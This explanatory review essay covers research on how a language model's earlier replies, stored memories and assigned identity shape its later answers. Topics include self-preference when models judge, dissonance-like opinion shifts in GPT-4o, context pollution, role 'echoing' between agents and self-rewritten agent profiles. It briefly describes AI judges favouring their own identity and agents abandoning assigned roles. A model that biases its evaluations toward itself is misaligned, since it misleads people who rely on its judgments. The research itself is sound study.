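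On the public ChatGPT site, GPT-4o made the self-favoring match for 98% of the words when the rival was Gemini and 90% when it was Claude. Through OpenAI's interface for developers, the figures were 53% and 51%, no different from chance. The likely reason is that the public site's system prompt tells the model it is ChatGPT, while the developer interface adds no such line. Lehr and colleagues therefore supplied an identity themselves:

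| What the system prompt told GPT-4o | Matches favoring GPT over Gemini | Matches favoring GPT over Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about its identity | 53% | 51% |
| That it was ChatGPT | 94% | 91% |
| That it was the rival | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash behaved similarly, though telling it that it was ChatGPT only reduced its preference for Gemini over GPT to about chance. The preference also moved to Kingo, an invented model, when the prompt assigned that identity. The mention of a name alone can't explain this, because "You are not ChatGPT" did not produce the same preference for GPT.

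Lehr and colleagues also reject role-playing as an explanation, because the bias barely changed when they told the models to be neutral. This is weaker evidence than they suggest, because a model can play the role of ChatGPT and still fail to be neutral when asked, just as models fail to follow many other instructions.

The effect was much smaller in practical judgments. When GPT-4o was told it was ChatGPT, it rated a job candidate who praised GPT at 5.17 on a seven-point scale and one who praised Gemini at 4.98. When told it was Gemini, it rated them at 5.05 and 5.12 respectively. Across all tests with job candidates, security software and medical chatbots, the models significantly favored the option linked to their assigned identity in 20 of 24 comparisons.

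A label on a text can have a similar effect without naming any model. In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues described sets of story elements either as "your own selection" or as the work of another language model. The first label raised ratings by 0.43 points on average, regardless of who had made the selection. On research proposals, it raised overall ratings by about 0.2 points out of 10 but slightly lowered ratings for feasibility. Khullar and colleagues' labels usually changed code ratings by less than half a point out of 10, which may be a similar result.

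### Style, recognition and identity

Familiarity of style is the best-supported explanation for self-preference when the text has no label. It fits the perplexity results, the effect of rewriting answers, and the lack of an average preference when all models chose from the same sentences. There may be little self-preference to explain, since most of what earlier studies found also appeared when the judge had no answer of its own in the comparison.

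The evidence that recognition causes preference comes mainly from the training experiment with news summaries, and that result has a plausible alternative explanation. Lindsey's test is better evidence that models can recognize their own output, but it covered only recognition within a conversation and did not measure preference.

Assigned identity matters when the context states who the model is or who wrote a text. It can't by itself explain a preference between two unlabeled texts, because the model would still have to identify which one was its own. A useful experiment would be to tell GPT-4o that it is Gemini and have it compare unlabeled answers from the two models. If it still favored GPT-4o's answers more than their quality justified, the preference would follow style. If it switched to Gemini's, it would have to be identifying the authors and favoring the one that matched its assigned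 identity.

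## Opinions and traits after the model has expressed them

Researchers have a model argue for an opinion or talk about itself, then check whether its later answers differ from those it gives after doing something else. They can't count errors, as they can with a latitude or a running total, because an opinion of a politician or a model's account of its own personality usually isn't right or wrong.

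### Essays about Putin

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when their beliefs or actions conflict. They often relieve it by changing a belief. Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are or even more so* (2025) gives the example of a smoker who knows the dangers but may question the evidence, or think of a 90-year-old grandmother who smokes heavily.

Psychologists often study cognitive dissonance by asking people to write an essay against their own view. The writers' views then tend to move toward the position they argued, but mainly if they feel they chose to write the essay. Someone whose boss demanded the essay can attribute writing it to that demand.

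*Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, tested this with GPT-4o. In the preprint's first experiment, GPT-4o wrote one essay in each of 150 chats, with 50 in favor of Vladimir Putin, 50 against him, and 50 about the normal distribution. For the Putin essays, the researchers told GPT-4o that it could choose a side, but that one kind of essay would be more useful.

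GPT-4o then rated Putin's leadership, impact on Russia, economic effectiveness and vision on seven-point scales. The team told the model that this was an unrelated task and asked for its "true perceptions" rather than answers based on the essay. Because ratings varied by day and by account, the team always ran one chat of each kind together.

The team combined the four ratings into a score with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. GPT-4o's average score for Putin was 1.04 after a favorable essay, 0.00 after the unrelated one and −1.03 after a critical one. According to the Harvard Gazette, ratings of overall leadership were 1.5 points higher after favorable essays than after critical ones.

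To compare these shifts with human results, Lehr and colleagues used Cohen's d:

d = (average in one condition − average in the other) / standard deviation within the conditions

Between the favorable and critical essays, d was 3.78, but comparing this with the much smaller values such experiments find in people is misleading. The standard deviation here reflects how much one model's answers vary between chats, whereas in a human experiment it reflects how much people disagree about Putin. The same shift in points would give a much smaller d in a group of people with differing opinions.

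The ratings also moved equally far in both directions. Dissonance could explain this if GPT-4o started out roughly neutral about Putin, so that both essays conflicted with its initial rating. If it already rated him low, criticizing him should have created little dissonance.

### Being told that it could choose

Lehr and colleagues considered a simpler explanation, which they call a context window effect. A favorable essay in the context may just make favorable text more likely to follow. They reasoned that this effect shouldn't depend on whether the model had a choice, and tested this in 900 more chats. In half, they told GPT-4o that it could "freely choose", as before. In the other half, they ordered it to write a particular essay.

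| Essay | Average score for Putin, essay ordered | Average score for Putin, choice offered |
|---|---|---|
| In favor of Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Normal distribution | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The gap between the favorable and critical essays was 1.76 when the model wrote under orders and 2.32 when it had a choice. Choice widened the gap by about a third, but most of the gap appeared even without choice. In people, an essay written under orders usually has little effect. Lehr and colleagues accept that a second mechanism, such as the context window effect, may operate in GPT-4o.

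Relative to the scores after the unrelated essay, offering a choice added 0.29 to the rise after a favorable essay and 0.27 to the fall after a critical one. The second figure is larger than the 0.17 difference between the two critical-essay averages because offering a choice also slightly raised the score after the unrelated essay.

GPT-4o might have written more persuasive essays when it had a choice. To check this, the team had Claude 3.5 rate all 600 Putin essays for quality and for how favorable they were. Adjusting for these ratings barely changed the effect of choice, but the ratings may have missed some relevant difference. A stricter test would swap the essays between the chats that offered GPT-4o a choice and the chats that ordered it to write.

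Lehr and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has a "functional analog" of a human self, but stress that this doesn't imply consciousness. Their result may not require even a functional self. Someone who volunteers to praise Putin probably likes him more than someone who does it under orders, and a model that has learned this about human writers would continue a conversation differently depending on whether the praise was voluntary. This explanation resembles self-perception theory, a rival to dissonance theory, which holds that people infer their attitudes from what they have done. It is also close to the idea that a model uses its earlier latitude answer as a cue.

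### Essays supplied by the user

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, a letter to PNAS, object that a context window effect isn't a rival explanation, since everything in a conversation affects the model through its context. They add that small, arbitrary changes to a prompt can greatly change a model's output, and that Lehr and colleagues have not shown that the effect of choice is any different. This is a reasonable objection to a result from one model and one public figure. Repeating the experiment with several wordings of the order and the offer would help answer it.

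Cummins and colleagues also repeated the first experiment with a new condition in which the user supplied the essay. They ran it on the chat website, through the developer interface, and as a single text with tags showing who wrote each part. In every version, the ratings moved toward the essay, whether or not the model had written it. GPT-4o's shift in the original experiment is therefore poor evidence of dissonance, because the model has no past behavior to justify when the user supplies the essay.

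However, their claim that the model doesn't meaningfully distinguish its own text from the user's is too strong. An effect can appear in both conditions but differ in size or cause. A user who supplies an essay praising Putin may seem to admire him, and models tend to agree with users, which could explain the effect in that condition. Gemma 3 12B no longer favored its earlier latitude answer when the prompt attributed that answer to another model.

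The letter also does not test the effect of choice, which was the main evidence for dissonance. In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) respond that they claimed only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance, and they present new data that they say invalidate the letter's evidence.

The most informative experiment would vary both choice and authorship. For example, the essay could stay in the assistant turn while a later message attributed it to another model. If offering a choice still widened the gap in ratings, the effect would be unlikely to depend on the model treating the essay as its own.

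### Moral judgments attributed to the model

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, varied who had supposedly held an opinion, without asking the model to defend it in writing. They gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether it is acceptable to break a promise to prevent serious harm, and recorded the probability each model gave to each answer on a seven-point scale. They then presented the dilemma again with an answer the model had not favored, described as the previous answer of the model itself, the user or another AI. A model counted as committed if it now gave the planted answer a higher probability than the answer it had originally favored.

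GPT-4o committed in 91% of cases when the prompt attributed the answer to GPT-4o itself, 44% when it attributed the answer to the user, and 17% when it attributed the answer to another AI. The label affected GPT-5.4 much less. Its rates for answers labeled as its own and as another AI's differed by 5 points, compared with 74 for GPT-4o. The results about Putin may therefore not carry over to later OpenAI models.

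Wang and Koch report a similar decline across all the models they call newer, where this gap was between 5 and 27 points. They define that group loosely, since it includes Phi-4, which they place among the older or smaller models in another experiment.

Labels had little effect on code ratings in the study by Khullar and colleagues. One reason for the difference may be that a model can check a patch for faults, whereas a moral dilemma has no agreed answer. A model may also take a reminder of its previous answer as a hint that the user wants consistency.

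The exact wording of the reminder mattered greatly. On 20 of the dilemmas, GPT-4o committed in 81% of cases when the prompt contained both "Note that" and "your", 24% with only "your", 13% with only "Note that", and 11% with neither. Wang and Koch attribute the effect to "your". This fits Qwen-3.7-Max, where that word was enough on its own, but in GPT-4o most of the effect required both. This sensitivity to an incidental phrase supports Cummins and colleagues' warning about reading too much into one pair of prompts.

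Wang and Koch then added an argument for the model's original favorite. Seven of the eight models kept the planted answer in only 26 to 47% of cases, while Qwen-2.5, a small model, kept it in 86%. For all but Qwen-2.5, these figures contradict Wang and Koch's description of the commitments as durable and their claim that the argument overturned only a minority of them. The test also provides little evidence about whether models stick to an earlier reply, because the argument came in a separate request that restated the planted answer and the models had no reply of their own to stick to.

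### Questionnaires during long conversations

Models can also change how they describe themselves. In *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a model discuss 36 personal questions on subjects such as friendship, regret and death. After the 12th, 24th and 36th questions, the model filled in 14 psychological questionnaires with the conversation so far in its context. The team tested nine models, with 20 conversations each, and looked for significant changes on 40 scales.

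Choi and colleagues conclude that larger models drift more. In the Llama 3.1 family, 23 scales showed no significant change for the 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 6 for the 70-billion model and 7 for the 405-billion model. The larger model also had fewer such scales in the Mixtral family (19 against 27) and the Qwen2 family (16 against 20). GPT-4o had 5.

These counts don't measure how far the answers moved. If a large model answers more consistently, a smaller change is enough to be significant. The Llama results also suggest that beyond some size, larger models are no more stable, since the 405-billion-parameter version was about as stable as one a sixth of its size.

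Choi and colleagues suggest that larger models drift because they invent personal details and then treat them as facts about themselves. Smaller models more often replied that they were an AI or explained the subject in general terms, so they may have seemed stable only because they never really took part in the conversations. This explanation would make the drift a case of self-conditioning, but it is based on reading the conversations and analyzing their vocabulary rather than on an experiment. The details invented by the conversation partner were also in the context and may have influenced the model. To separate the two influences, researchers could remove the invented details from one speaker's turns at a time before giving the questionnaires.

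The team also gave GPT-4o and the largest Llama personas, each with a name, an age and a personality. One set of personas was emotionally sensitive and the other was outgoing and goal-oriented. A persona made little difference to GPT-4o, which had 6 stable scales with the sensitive personas and 2 with the outgoing ones. Llama had 10 and 16, up from 7 without a persona. The team ran only 10 conversations per set of personas, which makes changes harder to detect and may explain some of Llama's apparent improvement.

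### Reported traits and behavior

A questionnaire records what a model says about itself. After a long conversation, a model might rate itself as more agreeable but still contradict users as often as before. Similarly, GPT-4o's ratings of Putin don't show whether it would go on to summarize news about him more favorably.

Results can differ sharply depending on the measure. For example, telling GPT-4o that it was ChatGPT affected its word associations far more than its ratings of job candidates.

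In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had agents with opposing roles, such as a customer and a seller, interact with each other. Sometimes an agent dropped its role and began to mirror its partner, as when a customer's agent started to talk like the seller. Across more than 2,500 conversations, the average rate of this failure was 32.8% with reasoning models and 37.7% with non-reasoning versions. More reasoning effort did not help, and better prompts reduced the problem without eliminating it. Since 93% of the conversations still reached their end, a developer who checked only for completion would have missed most of these failures.

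In echoing, an agent's behavior shifts from the role it began with toward its partner's role, so the agent's own text is not the obvious cause. Its own turns could still prolong the failure. Once a customer's agent has spoken as the seller, that reply is in its context as an example of how it talks. Rewriting only that reply in the customer's voice would show whether the agent then returns to its role.

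Choi and colleagues measured reported traits, and Shekkizhar and colleagues measured behavior, so neither study can show whether the two change together. A researcher could test this by asking a model to describe how cautious it is and then giving it a task in which it could delete files without asking. Other copies of the model would do the same task after describing something unrelated, or after reading the same description attributed to another model. If describing itself as cautious made the model more likely to call itself cautious later but no less likely to delete files without asking, the description would have changed only its self-report.

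## Chats with the model's earlier replies removed

If a model's earlier replies make its later ones worse, removing them from the context should help. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, using real conversations, in which people change the subject, correct the model or ask for another version of what it wrote. Models often answered about as well with far less of the conversation in their context, but some requests made no sense without the earlier replies.

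### Five versions of the same history

The team took 350 conversations from two public collections, WildChat and ShareLM. Each had 5 to 10 rounds, with one user message and one reply per round. GPT-5.2 and three open models (GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model) answered the users' messages from the second round on, once with the full history and once with each of four shorter versions. GPT-5 then compared each shorter-history reply with the full-history reply and picked a winner or a tie, separately for quality and for staying on topic.

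| What the model saw besides the new message | Models that did about as well as with the full history: quality | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|
| All user messages, and a one-sentence summary of each reply | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Only the last user message and reply | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| All user messages, and a placeholder for each reply | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

"About as well" here includes even cases where the 95% confidence intervals of the two win rates were up to 10 percentage points apart, so a shorter history could lose clearly more often than it won and still count as doing about as well.

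Summaries worked best and often beat the full history, while using roughly an eighth of the context. Keeping only the last exchange, much like the sliding window in the running-sum task, saved about as much context. Summaries also made the models' replies about 25% shorter. In one chat, a user asked why a method for training neural networks divides by a certain term, and then whether this would slow down a network that was far from the right solution. With the full history, the model listed eight points, most of which answered the first question again. With summaries, it listed four points that addressed the new question.

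Many messages also needed no history. GPT-5 classified 36.4% of the users' later messages as self-contained, such as a request to outline an unmade Wes Anderson film after a request about Christopher Nolan. Another 30.5% gave concrete feedback ("Use Python instead of Java for the code example"), which a model can often follow using only the user's messages. The remaining 33.1% referred back without saying what to change. In both groups of follow-ups, replies written with placeholders still won roughly 40% of comparisons for Qwen3-4B and 30% for GPT-5.2. These shares come from fairly short chats, and someone who spends a day on one program with a coding agent probably sends fewer self-contained messages.

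### The judge

Self-preference can't explain these results, because both replies in each comparison came from the same model. One of the researchers also judged 80 comparisons and agreed with GPT-5 on quality in 74 of them.

GPT-5 judged the replies with the whole conversation in its input, so the earlier replies might have affected its judgments too. When Huang and colleagues gave it only the user messages, the placeholder version often did about as well as the full-history version. But without the earlier replies, the judge can't detect when a new reply contradicts or ignores one of them.

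Limits on output length may have helped the summaries. Qwen3-4B could produce at most 1,024 tokens with thinking mode on, and GPT-OSS-20B 2,048. GPT-5 flagged some replies from both models as incomplete, and a shorter reply is more likely to fit within the limit. The placeholder version came with an instruction to focus only on the user's latest message, which could have kept a model on topic even if the old replies had been left in.

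### Replies from other models

In the main experiment, the earlier replies came from the datasets. GPT-4 models wrote the replies in WildChat, for example, so Qwen3-4B read another model's replies in its own assistant turns. The main results therefore show how models respond to text in assistant turns, which may differ from how they respond to text they wrote.

Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with each model's own replies fed back into its context, and this time the case for removing them was stronger. The DeepSeek model and GPT-OSS-20B did better with placeholders than with the full history, although the DeepSeek model did slightly better with the full history when the judge saw only its final answers and not its reasoning. Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 still gave better replies with the full history, but stayed on topic about equally well without it.

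This doesn't mean that models are swayed more by their own writing, because the users' messages were originally written in response to other replies. In one WildChat conversation, the user asked for references and then complained, "The second one is not working." If the model under test had suggested different references, this complaint would be about something that wasn't in its history. Such mismatches are visible when the history contains the model's own replies in full, but not when placeholders replace them. A fair comparison would need real or simulated users who respond to what the model has just written.

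### Context pollution

Context pollution happens when errors, inventions or stylistic habits from earlier assistant turns carry over into later ones. In Huang and colleagues' main example, a user asked GPT-5.2 for code to plot data with UMAP, a method that places similar items close together on a flat map. The model's code measured similarity by Jaccard distance, which suits yes/no data. The user later wrote, "Use TSNE instead", naming a similar method, and the model kept the Jaccard setting. Without its earlier replies in the context, the model left the setting out.

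The team calls this a bug because it says t-SNE can't work with Jaccard distance, but t-SNE in scikit-learn, the software library the code used, does support that measure, which also suits yes/no data. The example is better evidence that the old code influenced the new code than that the influence did any harm.

They also give a clearer example, in which Qwen3-4B wrote a paper on novels with child narrators and wrongly included *The Bell Jar* and *The Handmaid's Tale*, which both have adult narrators. The user then supplied a different essay, which mentioned neither book, and asked for an abstract of it. The model put both books in the abstract, but mentioned neither when its earlier replies were removed from the chat.

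To estimate how common this is, the team had Claude Haiku 4.5 read 729 replies by GPT-5.2 in 150 WildChat conversations. They told Haiku to flag a reply only if earlier replies had influenced it in a clearly harmful or incorrect way. Haiku flagged 104 replies (14.3%) in 59 conversations. The most common fault, with 39 cases, was keeping to the content or format of an earlier reply when the user had asked for something else. Incorrect code accounted for 30 cases and false facts for 27.

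The researchers checked some of the flagged replies by hand but report no rate of false alarms or missed cases. Haiku also had to infer the cause of each fault from a single conversation. A model that gets a fact wrong twice may have copied its first answer, or it may have made the same mistake without relying on that answer.

Huang and colleagues then tested whether the content of the earlier replies mattered or just their length. In the 96 flagged cases from the three most common categories, they replaced all earlier replies with Wikipedia passages or random code of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. Haiku found no pollution in any of the new answers.

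This result is less decisive than it looks. Haiku's task was to detect harmful influence from earlier replies, and replacing those replies with random text left almost nothing to detect. Some faults would also have disappeared simply because GPT-5.2 answered a second time. The team could have checked for both problems by also having GPT-5.2 answer again with the original history, and by counting all errors, whatever their apparent source.

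In one of these tests, GPT-5.2 apologized for its earlier replies, which it described as "unrelated garbage text". The filler's placement in assistant turns was the only sign that the model had written it, but the model still treated it as its own.

### Problems revealed one message at a time

Tasks with a known right answer can be scored without a judge. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) split ordinary test questions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal one piece per message. For instance, a user might ask how much Ana spent on pens, then add that she bought six, then that each cost $2, then that she had a 10% discount. After the last message, the model can work out the answer, $10.80, but it may already have guessed a price or given a total of $12.

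*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) cites the main result from Laban's team, an average drop of 39% across 15 models and six kinds of task. According to Huang and colleagues, Laban's team mainly blamed the models' habit of assuming missing details and attempting a full solution too early. Once a model had gone wrong, it tended not to recover. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that when Laban's team tested models from GPT-5 onward, the loss had shrunk only to 33%, though some models lost just 10 to 20% on Python tasks.

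Huang and colleagues ran their four models on 103 of the split math problems. Replacing the earlier replies with placeholders recovered part of the lost accuracy. In the cases they inspected, a model had either invented a detail early on and kept using it, or repeated a flawed argument until it concluded the problem was impossible.

*MAIGO* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect more precisely. In each conversation, Qwen2.5-7B received a problem in pieces and then wrote the final answer twice, once with its earlier replies in place and once with all of them deleted.

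| Task | Correct with earlier replies | Correct without them |
|---|---|---|
| Math word problems | 60% | 78% |
| Calls to software functions | 17% | 54% |
| Database queries | 38% | 43% |
| Python functions | 74% | 80% |

The gain on Python functions could be due to chance, but the other three gains are statistically significant. Because the replies were the model's own and the user's messages were the same in both versions, these results are stronger evidence of harmful self-conditioning than the results from real chats. The replies seem to do the most harm in function calls, where the model can settle on the details of a call before the user has given them all.

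Deleting replies also shortens the context, which could itself improve the answers. *Same Evidence, Different Answers* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this with Qwen3-8B by replacing each earlier reply with a neutral acknowledgment of the same length. The model's probabilities for the final answer moved closer to those it gave when the whole problem was in one prompt. Splitting the problem by itself lowered math accuracy only slightly, from 90.2% with the original problem to 87.4% with all the pieces in a single message. Accuracy was 65.9% when the pieces came one at a time with the model's replies between them.

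It is still unclear whether it matters that the replies are the model's own. Lin and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B complete problems with a wrong answer added. Accuracy fell from 90.2% to 33.0% when the wrong answer came as an earlier solution in an assistant turn, and to 63.1% when it came as a hint from the user. They warn against reading this as a comparison of roles, because a worked solution and a hint also differ in other ways.

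### When a model needs its earlier replies

Removing replies works so well on split problems because the user's messages contain everything the model needs. But if the user asks the model to sharpen the second sentence of its draft, the draft has to be in the context. Agents that use tools need their earlier turns even more. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* tested several models as customer-service agents for a telephone company, and with the assistant turns removed, every model completed 0% of the tasks. Those turns held the only record of what the agent had done and what its tools had returned. Pakhomov and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when they hid a mistake from an agent that still had to repair it.

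Huang and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier to decide, for each message, whether GPT-5.2 should see its earlier replies. It uses features of the conversation to estimate P, the probability that the judge would prefer the reply written with the full history. The software keeps the full history if

P − λ · (l / l̄) ≥ τ

Here l is the length of the earlier replies, l̄ is the average length, and λ and τ set how much quality to trade for a shorter context. At one setting, the system kept over 99% of the full history's performance while using 87% of the tokens, a small saving compared with the eightfold reduction from summaries. The classifier predicted the judge's choices only weakly, with an F1 score of about 0.61, where 1 is perfect.

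*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* proposes a more active method. Before the assistant replies, a separate analyzer model reads only the user's messages and writes a description of what the user wants. It then checks the assistant's work against this description. If it finds a fault, the software replaces the conversation with the description and an account of the work the analyzer judged correct.

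On split problems, with GPT-5-mini as both assistant and analyzer, this method achieved 55 to 84% of the gain from deleting every reply on three kinds of task, and more than the full gain on the fourth. In programming, accuracy rose from 15.8% to 64.4%. The team had selected difficult problems, so the gains would probably be smaller on an ordinary sample. On the telephone company tasks, the method avoided the collapse to 0% but scored 7 to 12 points lower than keeping the full history, a difference that was not significant over three runs.

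The analyzer could also adopt the assistant's misreadings. When it saw the assistant's replies while writing its description, accuracy on two of three kinds of task was lower than with no intervention. Telling it to rely only on what the user had said did not close the gap. Khullar and colleagues advise developers to have models judge work in a new context, but this result suggests that a new context offers limited protection if it includes the faulty text. The judging model should first work out what the user asked for without seeing the replies.

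### Training on cleaned histories

Another approach leaves the replies in the context and trains the model to answer as though they weren't there. Lin and colleagues call their version canonical-context distillation. It uses two copies of one model. The student reads the conversation, with its own premature replies in it, and writes a final answer y₁, …, y_T. The teacher, whose weights stay fixed, reads the complete problem in one prompt. It writes nothing, but computes how probable each next token would be at every point in the student's answer. Training then reduces the average difference between the two:

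loss = (1/T) Σ D(p_student(· | conversation, y₁ … y_{t−1}) ‖ p_teacher(· | complete problem, y₁ … y_{t−1}))

The KL divergence D(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p / q), where p is the student's distribution and q is the teacher's, is zero when the two are the same and grows as the student gives more probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. The teacher has no knowledge that the student lacks, so the student can only learn to use its existing knowledge despite the clutter in its context.

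After training on about 6,000 math conversations, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on split math problems rose from 65.9% to 82.5%, while its accuracy on complete problems stayed at 90.2%. The untrained model reached 72.8% on split problems when prompted to reset before answering. The average score on five other kinds of split task rose from 36.9 to 49.8 after training, although the training contained only math. Oddly, the smaller Qwen3-4B gained 15.9 points on these other tasks but only 1.7 in math.

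Zheng and colleagues also train the replies that come before the final one, because these later mislead the model. For each, the teacher receives the user's messages so far and none of the model's replies. It doesn't receive the complete problem at this stage, because the student would then learn to guess details the user hasn't given yet. Across four kinds of split task, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy rose from 52.8% to 66.1%, while its accuracy on complete tasks fell slightly, from 79.3% to 78.6%. Without the training on earlier replies, the average on split tasks reached only 61.6%.

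In math, this training helped about as much as deleting the replies. When Zheng and colleagues scored the final answers directly, the trained model got 79.9% right with its replies in the context, and the untrained model got 78% right with its replies deleted.

The training may not be specific to the model's own errors. Lin and colleagues' trained model scored 89.3% on complete problems when an assistant turn contained a wrong solution, and 88.3% when the user gave a wrong hint. The model seems to have learned to rely on the problem itself, regardless of who gives a wrong answer.

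Both methods could teach a model to ignore its earlier replies, because doing so never hurts its results on the split problems used in training. Lin and colleagues tested for this with problems that required information from an earlier assistant turn. The trained model answered 82.5% correctly, the same as on the original versions, though they describe the check as narrow. Neither team tested the trained models on requests to revise a draft, where ignoring earlier replies would do the most damage.

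## Notes that agents reread in later sessions

When a session ends, an agent loses its context and keeps only what it has stored. Most stored text is about work, such as how the agent solved a task or what it still has to do, but some describes the agent itself. Researchers have measured the effects of task records in some detail, but there is much less evidence about the effects of self-descriptions.

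### Solved tasks as examples

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three agents that store each finished task and what they did. EHRAgent writes code to answer questions about hospital records, AgentDriver plans a car's path for the next few seconds, and CIC-IoT Agent identifies attacks on a network from its traffic. For each new task, software finds the one to four most similar tasks in memory and puts them into the context as solved examples. Most runs used GPT-4o-mini.

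The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following. Some of the correlation would appear even if the agents ignored their memory, because similar tasks usually have similar answers. The paper's appendix also defines output similarity for AgentDriver as closeness to the correct path, which would measure accuracy rather than imitation.

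The team has more direct evidence that AgentDriver copies its own errors. When they let it retrieve the same stored tasks as before but replaced its planned paths with the correct ones, it immediately did better. When the agent stored every task it finished, the gap between the versions with and without corrected paths also widened over the run, as one would expect if the agent copied errors from memory, stored the results and then copied those.

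The errors don't have to be the agent's own to have this effect. In another run, the team added random noise to the correct paths that AgentDriver started with and let it store nothing new. Its performance dropped within 500 tasks.

### Filtering the records

The team compared four rules for what the agents stored. The figures are the share of tasks each agent completed correctly.

| What the agent stored | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
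|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond its starting records | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every finished task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks that a language model judged successful | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Tasks that passed a check against the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

All three agents did worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new, though the difference was tiny for CIC-IoT Agent. With the check against known answers, EHRAgent was three times as accurate as when it stored everything, and it kept 1,012 records instead of 2,411.

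This strict check stands in for a person who reviews each result. A working agent often has no such reviewer and must rely on a model's judgment, which gave mixed results. EHRAgent's only check was its own signal that the task was finished, but storing records on that basis nearly doubled its accuracy compared with storing nothing new. AgentDriver did worse when it stored the records its model judge approved than when it stored nothing new.

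Xiong and colleagues also tried deleting records that had repeatedly led to poor results. CIC-IoT Agent's accuracy rose from 63.3% to 67.7% when they used the strict check to identify poor results, but fell from 60.7% to 53.1% when they used a language model, because the model sometimes discarded useful records.

### Rules drawn from the agent's own runs

Many agents also store the lessons they draw from their records. An agent that does household chores might conclude that mugs are always in the kitchen. It would then look for mugs only there, and its records would show mugs only in kitchens. If someone deleted the lesson, the agent could infer it again from those records. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction.

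Researchers have found associations between the rules an agent stored earlier and those it generated later. This doesn't show that the earlier rules influenced the later ones, because an agent might also draw the same wrong conclusion twice for the same reason.

They also compared kinds of memory, using three models on household chores, online shopping and simple science experiments. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and setting, agents succeeded in 40.6% of tasks without memory, 53.5% with raw records of earlier runs, 49.0% with rules inferred from those records and 49.3% with both. Every kind of memory helped on average, despite the paper's title, but the rules helped less than the records. Adding rules to the records hurt Llama-4-Scout the most. It did worse with both than with either alone in all three settings. Of these options, having both worked best for Gemma-4-31B in two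 of the three settings.

### Profiles that agents rewrite

An agent's notes can describe the agent itself ("I give up too early") as well as the task (a rule about mugs). *MicroVerse* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) let agents write statements about themselves. Claude Haiku 4.5 played 25 characters in a simulated desert with little water. The researchers wrote a profile of each character's values, moral boundaries, personality and goals, and gave the agent a copy it could edit.

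Once an agent had stored enough important memories, the software showed it the researchers' original profile and a copy, and asked whether it wanted to revise the copy. The prompt for every later decision then included both, as the initial and current profiles, so an agent that had made revisions kept rereading its own words alongside the original.

Over nine runs, the agents added 111 moral boundaries, 27 of them about self-deception. One agent wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." Another agent, which played a water trader named Hale, revised its profile five times in a run in which Hale never completed a trade. The profile eventually described Hale as "capable of self-deception".

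From the second revision on, the agent playing Hale started from text it had already rewritten, so the earlier revisions may have contributed to the later ones. Ng and colleagues point out other plausible causes. Showing an agent two versions of itself may imply that it is expected to change, and Claude's training may favor this kind of moral language. The count is provisional because the team chose the category of self-deception after reading the additions and had no independent raters check it.

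In a second set of shorter runs, only 8 of 75 agents revised their profiles. Agents that ran out of water early had no chance to revise theirs. In six of the nine longer runs, Hale died before the first revision.

Ng and colleagues measured changes in the text, and they stress that a new boundary doesn't show that an agent's values or actions have changed. The simulation would allow a direct test, since agents in it can break their own boundaries. The researchers could copy an agent just after a revision, give one copy the new profile and the other only the original, and count how often each attacked or cheated other characters.

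An agent can apparently keep describing itself in the same way after its behavior has changed. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), researchers kept an agent's stored files and replaced the model that read them. Judged by what the agent said, its identity persisted in every condition, but with some pairs of models its decisions about whether to comply changed significantly, by more than reloading the same model would explain.

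### Restoring an earlier self-description

In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) scored what an agent did after its self-description changed, but the experimenter supplied the text. One version described GPT-4.1-mini as careful and aware of uncertainty, and the other as concise and decisive. The agent then gave advice on five difficult situations, such as whether to release a security patch when some monitoring data was missing. A second model, GPT-4.1, scored how strongly the advice showed the decisive style.

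| Self-description in the context | Stored memories | Score for decisive style |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | None | 2.0 |
| Decisive | None | 7.0 |
| Decisive | From sessions with the decisive version | 7.0 |
| Careful, restored after those sessions | From sessions with the decisive version | 5.4 |

The decisive description raised the score by 5.0 points. After Tallam restored the careful description, the score was still 3.4 points above where it had started, which is 68% of the increase. Tallam concludes that the memories preserved about two-thirds of the shift.

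A simpler explanation, though, is that the memories came from conversations in which users rewarded speed and confidence. An agent that remembers such users has a good reason to answer quickly, whatever its self-description was when it stored the memories. Tallam didn't test an agent that kept the careful description throughout and dealt with the same users. If that agent had also scored 5.4, the decisive description would have had no lasting effect on the score.

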